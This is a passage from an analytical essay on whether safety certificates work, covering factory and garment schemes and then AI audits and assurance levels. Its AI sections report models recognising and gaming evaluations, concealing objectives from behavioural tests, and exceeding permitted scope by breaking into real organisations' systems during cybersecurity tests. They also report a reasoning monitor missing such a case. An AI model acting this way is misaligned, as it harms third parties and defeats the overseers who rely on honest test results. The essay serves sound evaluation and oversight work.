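The outcome measure also has a weakness, because a site counted as in breach only if a regulator recorded a breach. Regulators told Potoski and Prakash that they thought well of ISO 14001, and one called it the "gold standard" of its type. If regulators visited certified sites less often or judged them more leniently, recorded breaches would fall even if conduct stayed the same. The study controlled for inspections in 1995 and 1996, but not for those in the years when it measured compliance.

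Emissions are a better measure in this respect, although companies report their own. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that certified sites reduced emissions more than others. But *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. The published version, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (2019), covers US makers of transport equipment and suggests that the standard may help at large firms.

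ISO 9001, the related standard for quality management, seems at first to have large benefits. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that adopters were much less likely to go out of business than matched companies. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

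ISO 9001 alone probably does not explain the survival result. A company close to bankruptcy is unlikely to pay for a new certificate, while one that expects a large order may need it to win the contract. Matching companies on past sales and size cannot fully account for these differences in prospects.

The kind of firm that adopts OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety, seems to differ between countries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that certified US workplaces already had fewer injuries than similar ones and improved further after certification. In Spain, however, research on 5,147 firms found only a loose link between certification and accident rates, and evidence that the standard attracted firms with worse records. Buyers therefore can't assume that a certificate's good results in one market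 will hold in another.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In May 2013, three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, clothing companies and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined. Joining was voluntary, but the agreement legally bound its members. The Accord didn't issue certificates in the usual sense, but a factory had to stay in good standing to sell to any member. It covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers.

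| | Audits at Rana Plaza | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the programme | Clothing companies | Companies and unions in equal numbers, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization |
| Who inspected | Social auditors | Engineers working for the Accord |
| What they checked | Working conditions, but not the building's structure | Structure, fire safety and electrical wiring |
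| Who could read the results | The client or other member companies | Anyone |
| What happened after a bad report | Loblaw took no action at New Wave | The factory had to make repairs by a deadline or lose all member companies as customers |

Member companies paid for the programme according to how much they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through loans or higher prices. Unions could take a company that broke its promises to binding arbitration. They brought two cases in 2016, and both were settled. In one settlement, the company agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers.

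By October 2014 the engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found hazards in every one, more than 80,000 in total, or about 72 per factory. Seventeen factories were so structurally weak that the engineers recommended stopping production. By the end of the Accord's first five years in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Nearly 200 factories lost the right to supply Accord members because they failed to make repairs.

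These figures are much better evidence than a pass rate, because engineers went back to check the repairs and published their findings. But a missing sign and an overloaded column count equally toward the 85%. Many factories were years behind schedule, and the unfinished work included expensive items such as fire alarms.

Evidence that the Accord saved lives is less direct. Between April 2005 and April 2013, four garment buildings in or near Dhaka collapsed, beginning with Spectrum and ending with Rana Plaza. No comparable collapse followed in the next eight years. At the earlier rate of four in eight years, the chance of having none would have been only about 2% (*e*<sup>−4</sup>). But that rate is exaggerated, because the period was chosen to begin and end with a collapse. Leaving out those two collapses raises the chance to about 14% (*e*<sup>−2</sup>).

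Any scheme founded after a disaster is likely to look successful, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one. Other changes also accompanied the Accord. The government increased its inspections, and the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of mainly North American companies, ran a similar programme.

The economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised test of one part of the Alliance's work. She worked with 29 buyers to enforce a legal requirement for worker safety committees at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories. Stronger committees produced small improvements in safety without reducing wages, employment or productivity, but factories with poor management did not improve. The experiment supports the idea that buyers can enforce safety rules, though it did not test structural repairs or the Accord's arbitration.

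Factory owners complained that they paid most of the repair costs while buyers kept pushing prices down. Labour groups thought deadlines slipped too easily. The programme also left out many subcontractors. A factory that lost its member customers could still sell to other companies, so its workers might remain in an unsafe building.

Bangladesh's government and factory owners also objected to foreign companies and unions policing the industry. In 2020, after a long court dispute, the Accord handed its inspections to a local body controlled jointly by factory owners, buyers and unions. The change gave the programme more local legitimacy but also let the inspected firms influence enforcement. The companies and unions signed a new international agreement in 2021 and later extended it to Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises factory had burned down.

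I think the Accord is the best available model of a private safety scheme. I base that mainly on its repairs and its powers, because nobody has measured how many deaths it prevented. But it had unusual advantages. The hazards were physical and well understood, and the Rana Plaza collapse had put great pressure on companies to sign.

### Inspections assigned by lottery

The clearest evidence of what inspections achieve comes from government regulators. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected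 no harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

A larger study by the same team found a smaller effect. It used a federal programme that aimed inspections at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Many of these had probably just had a bad year, so their injuries would have fallen anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of inspections. But the regulator had chosen among the 13,251 workplaces by lottery, so the researchers could compare those selected with those not selected, which had the same tendency to improve.

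Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports on its page *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Among workplaces that were actually inspected, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), so Arnold Ventures calls it highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

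Even a 4% reduction can be worth paying for. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, not counting employers' spending on improvements. Still, the small effect is a reason to doubt large claims for certification, since private auditors lack a government inspector's powers. To reduce injuries much further, a private scheme would probably need to demand more than an ordinary inspection does, as the Accord did by requiring repairs.

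Voluntary schemes could run lotteries too. A scheme with more applicants than its auditors can handle at once could draw lots to decide which firms are audited first, then compare them with the firms still waiting. It could also give a random half of its certified firms an extra visit each year, which would show whether those visits are worth their cost.

### What an AI scheme would need to record

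Researchers could run the same tests on an AI certificate only if the scheme collected the right data from the start. The most important data would be records of incidents and near misses at developers with and without the certificate. A near miss might be an AI agent obtaining a password it should not have but triggering an alarm before it can use the password.

| What to record | Why researchers need it |
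|---|---|
| Every application, including rejections and withdrawals | To compare developers that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed |
| Incidents and near misses for several years before certification | To see whether certified developers were already safer |
| The same reports from developers that never applied | To estimate what would have happened without the scheme |
| How much each system was used, such as the hours agents ran with internet access | To turn counts into rates |
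| Who discovered each event, and how | To distinguish more incidents from better detection |
| The date and scope of each certificate | To link events to the systems that auditors had examined |

Raw counts of reported near misses would put developers that look for problems at a disadvantage. Suppose one developer has 20 near misses and detects 80% of them, while another has 40 and detects 25%. The first reports 16 and the second reports 10, so the safer developer looks worse. An independent team could correct for this by staging harmless incidents and measuring what share each developer detects. Dividing the reported numbers by those detection rates gives the true figures of 20 and 40.

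Getting reports from uncertified developers probably requires a law. California's SB 53 already makes large frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state, whether or not they hold a certificate. But its definition of an incident mostly covers events in which someone has been hurt, which leaves out many near misses. The state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will also be anonymous and aggregated, so outside researchers could not link incidents to certificates. The state could fix this without naming developers by publishing separate totals for audited and unaudited systems.

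Developers may hide near misses if reporting them leads to fines or lawsuits. In US aviation, pilots can report to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. An AI scheme could offer similar protection for near misses while still penalising developers that conceal them.

The small number of frontier developers is harder to overcome. With five certified companies and five others, one unusual company could determine the result. Randomly choosing which systems to audit within each company could provide more data. If a developer runs 200 separate groups of AI agents, auditors could examine a random 100 and compare how often agents in each half exceed their permissions. This would measure the effect of auditing a system, but not any effect on the company as a whole. Staff who learned from an audit might also improve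 the unaudited groups.

### Why rare disasters defeat simple counts

Suppose an uncertified developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and certification halves it. With five certified and five uncertified developers, there is a 47% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in ten years (0.99<sup>50</sup> × 0.995<sup>50</sup>). The data would then look the same as if certification did nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need data on about 70 catastrophes. At these rates, it would take roughly 900 years for the ten developers to cause that many.

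A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ten developers each go five years without a catastrophe, those 50 developer-years rule out only an annual risk above about 6% per developer, with 95% confidence. At 6%, the chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 46%.

Near misses provide more data than catastrophes, but the data is useful only if both have the same causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had wrongly treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refining processes were safe. Slips and falls usually have different causes from tank overflows, so a drop in one is weak evidence that the other is less likely. Similarly, a drop in offensive chatbot answers would be poor evidence that a developer could stop a model from helping to make a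 biological weapon.

Researchers can instead test each safeguard and combine the results. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and a separate monitoring system misses one in 50 of those that get through, both will fail about once in 5,000 dangerous requests. Researchers can measure rates like these with thousands of test requests, without waiting for a disaster. But they must test the monitoring system on requests that got past the filter. If the same trick defeats both safeguards, the monitoring system may miss nearly all of those requests, and the combined failure rate could be close to one in 100.

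## Checking an AI safety certificate step by step

Nobody can yet look up whether certified AI developers cause less harm than others, so anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI safety certificate has to examine how the developer and the auditor produced it. Certification failures in other industries, such as garment manufacturing and peanut processing, suggest what to ask, but some answers are harder to get for AI and others are easier.

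### How far the comparison holds

An auditor in Gujarat could compare a chimney's emissions with a legal limit, but frontier AI models have no such limit, and for some dangers nobody agrees on what to measure. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability. But they argue that these tests can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

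PIP also concealed its industrial silicone from auditors, but inspectors later found the containers. To find something hidden in a model, an auditor may have to examine its internal computations, and the methods for doing this are immature. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, more than 90% of the flagged answers would be honest. Outside auditors also rarely get the access needed to run such a test.

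A standards body can state in its standard that no accepted method exists for checking a particular claim, and rule out certifying that claim.

Developers also know much more about their models than auditors do. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a published report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had access to unpublished material, found in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic may still have been right about the risk, but outsiders without that material were less able to judge.

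There are also so few developers and evaluators that accident statistics are uninformative, and a single evaluator's mistake can affect several of the leading companies at once.

In other ways, AI is easier to audit than a factory. An auditor can give the same version of a model the same task thousands of times, whereas nobody can repeat the day of the audit at Jensen Farms. Computers can also record a model's actions and search the records automatically. In September 2026 Anthropic reported searching about 481 million records for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed.

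An outside auditor can check a certificate step by step only if the developer shares the model and the records. Otherwise, only the developer can rerun the tests and search the logs, and everyone else has to trust its account.

### Models that recognise tests

Factory managers can stage an audit because someone tells them the date, whereas a model can often detect a test from the wording or structure of the task. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to read records of AI conversations and judge which came from tests. The leading commercial models did much better than chance, and four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

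There is also evidence that models can notice a test while taking it, which is harder than recognising one from a finished record. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Anthropic looked for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. Anthropic found them in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of cases in a test for destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations.

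*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely state in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, but warns that such statements give only a lower bound on how often models recognise one. An auditor who finds no mention of testing in the reasoning therefore can't assume that the model treated the test as real work.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. Training against covert actions made them less common, but it also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may appear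 only in tests.

The effect varies by model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing statements about testing had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models, and another in which the effects differed in size and direction between models. An auditor therefore has to measure the effect in the model the certificate covers.

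Vishwarupe and colleagues define the quantity to measure as

difference = rate of bad behaviour in tests − rate in ordinary use

In one example, a model behaves deceptively in 5% of tests, and the standard allows 10%. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher in ordinary use, it is 25% there, so the model passes the test but violates the standard in ordinary use. Running more of the same tests would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the problem.

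To estimate the difference, an auditor would give the model the same tasks in a setting close to ordinary use, then remove possible clues that it is being tested, one at a time, to see which matter. This is difficult for tasks that exist only as tests, and in those cases Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the claim about ordinary use undetermined. A finding that the model can do something dangerous still holds, because the model has already done it, but a finding that it rarely does so in real use may not.

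### Mistakes by evaluators

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been working in test environments built by Irregular, a company that sets up cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

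In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, and it obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

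Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames human oversight for the choice of name. It says that developers usually wanted results within 48 to 72 hours, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run.

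At that rate, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had less than a 10% chance of finding an incident. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine would have been a far better check, because it tests the safeguard directly instead of relying on signs that it has failed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a different mistake. It deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what other uses were allowed. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. AISI's security monitoring detected the activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Because AISI is a government body rather than a commercial contractor, financial pressure can't be the only reason evaluators make such mistakes.

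Anthropic's first account of its incidents was also incomplete. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its original search had missed. In July it had also said that the models believed they were in a simulation, but in September it called that claim too strong and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards dismissing evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had rerun its model Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not led it to expect problems this severe.

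Automated monitoring was also an incomplete safeguard. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents, one that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk. Newer monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour.

Irregular disclosed less. It declined to say whether its mistake had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Security experts later complained that its report omitted the total number of incidents (The Record, *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

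These were failures to contain a test rather than certificates given to unsafe models, but a faulty test environment can also distort the results. A model that spends hours attacking the wrong website may fail the exercise and look less capable than it is. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a client should be able to find out months later whether its tests used a faulty setup. To make that possible, the evaluator has to record the settings for every run.

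Evaluators also need to protect what developers share with them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence that the tested models had attacked third parties.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out what each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) requires and what it can miss. A higher level means greater confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether good or bad for the developer.

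| Level and confidence | Access | Trust in the company's statements | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing one system through its interface, plus a few internal documents | The auditor accepts most of them | Abilities that only skilled testing brings out, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer, with partial access to the inside of important systems, internal records and staff from several teams | The auditor relies mainly on its own evidence but assumes that the company is not deceiving it | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
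| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any part of the company | The auditor checks all important claims but assumes that the monitoring equipment works | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with that equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with unannounced inspections and checks of the computer hardware | The auditor assumes that the company may try to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has yet thought of |

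Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable in January and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought that if major investment began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were very unsure about both dates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

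They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost the smallest developer covered by the Illinois law 0.2% of its annual revenue. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for stopping at AAL-1, though a shortage of qualified auditors may be a better one.

Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AAL-1 finding may cover only a small part of the company. It does not show whether staff use a more dangerous model internally, or whether the servers holding the model weights are less secure than the interface customers use.

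Most outside evaluation was still at roughly this level in September 2026, when *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators had mostly tested models through an interface before release. There were two early exceptions. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked inside OpenAI, but could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly.

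Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. METR's later arrangement with Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, but it falls short of AAL-3 because METR's staff have limited access to information about the models' architecture.

### A hypothetical certificate

Suppose Developer X holds a certificate for Model M. The certificate is invented, but its terms resemble those of real audits in AI and other industries.

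| Term | What the certificate and audit report state |
|---|---|
| Headline | Model M is "certified safe against cyber misuse" |
| Scope | Model M as business customers use it, with its safety filter on |
| Criteria | M may complete no more than 2% of 200 simulated attacks on company networks |
| Result | M completed three attacks, or 1.5% |
| Auditor | Auditor Y, which X chose from four accredited firms |
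| Fee | $450,000, which X paid |
| Access | 15 working days in March 2027, through the customer interface, plus interviews with two employees whom X selected |
| Expiry | 31 March 2028, or earlier if X makes a "major change" |
| Sanctions | The scheme owner may suspend the certificate if X leaves a fault uncorrected for 90 days, but can't impose a fine |

In September 2027 an insurer considers covering damage from cyberattacks that customers carry out with M. It can't inspect M, so it asks one question about each step that produced the certificate.

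| Step | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | Would a dangerous model fail this test? | Results from the same test on a model that experts already know can break into networks |
| Joining the scheme | Whom has the scheme turned away? | A list of every application, rejection, withdrawal and expulsion |
| Choosing and paying the auditor | What would Y lose by failing X? | The contract, any other business between X and Y, and the names of auditors X approached first |
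| Inspecting the model | Does M behave the same way outside recognisable tests? | Results from matching tasks that look like ordinary work |
| Checking the records | Did Y test the version that customers use? | Server logs that Y collected directly, with a fingerprint of the model and its settings |
| Monitoring after the audit | What has changed since March? | A complete log of changes to the model, tools and filter |
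| Supervising the auditor | Who has rechecked Y's work? | A second team's results on a random sample of the tasks |
| Measuring the effect | Do certified developers cause less harm? | Incident rates for certified and uncertified developers, adjusted for how much customers use their models |

### What the answers reveal

Y's report includes no results from a model known to be dangerous, so the insurer can't tell how many real abilities the test would miss. Y also ran too few tasks to support the 2% limit. With three successes in 200 tasks, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. If M kept succeeding 1.5% of the time, Y would need roughly 2,000 tasks to show that the true rate was below 2%. An automated test can be run that many times, unlike a site inspection.

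The scheme has approved all 11 applications it has received, so it has never shown that it would refuse an unsafe developer. The applicants may all have been careful or fixed their faults during the audit, but the certificate alone is still weak evidence that X is safer than a developer without one.

X discloses that it first approached another auditor, which wanted eight weeks instead of three. That firm may have been slow, so the insurer should ask what it planned to do with the extra five weeks. Y has audited two of X's earlier models and hopes to audit the next one. Y's fee is within the estimated range for AAL-1, so there is no sign that it charged too little to do the work properly.

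Y used standard cybersecurity exercises and did not disguise any of them as ordinary work. The result may be accurate for the tests but too low for real use, and nobody has measured the difference. Y also accepted X's statement that the tested version was the one customers use. X could settle this by giving Y access to the server logs from March.

X's change log contains a more urgent problem. In June, X allowed M to run programs on customers' computers but did not count this as a major change. The March result therefore no longer applies to the product on sale, although the certificate will not expire for another six months.

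Y's accreditor read the final report, but no second team repeated any of the tests. Y kept the settings for every run, so it can trace the affected results if someone later finds a fault in the test environment. The contract limits Y's liability to its fee, so an insurer facing a large claim could recover little from Y. The scheme has collected no incident data.

### The claim the certificate supports

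After these answers, the insurer could replace the certificate's headline with a narrower statement:

> In March 2027 Auditor Y, which Developer X chose and paid, asked Model M to carry out 200 recognisably simulated attacks with its safety filter on. M completed three. If those tasks are representative, its success rate in such tests was probably below 4%. X states that customers were using the tested version at the time. The result does not cover M without its filter, M after X allowed it to run programs in June, or any other model X uses.

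This is an AAL-1 finding, but it is still useful. It shows that M could complete at least some of the attacks even with its filter on, which readers can't tell from the headline. It also gives the insurer a baseline for judging the effect of the June change.

The insurer could refuse cover until X pays for a new test with M's current tools. It could choose the auditor and ask for 2,000 tasks, half of them disguised as ordinary work, with a second team repeating a random fifth. If M completed many more of the disguised tasks than of the others, the insurer could base its price on that higher rate or decline to cover M.
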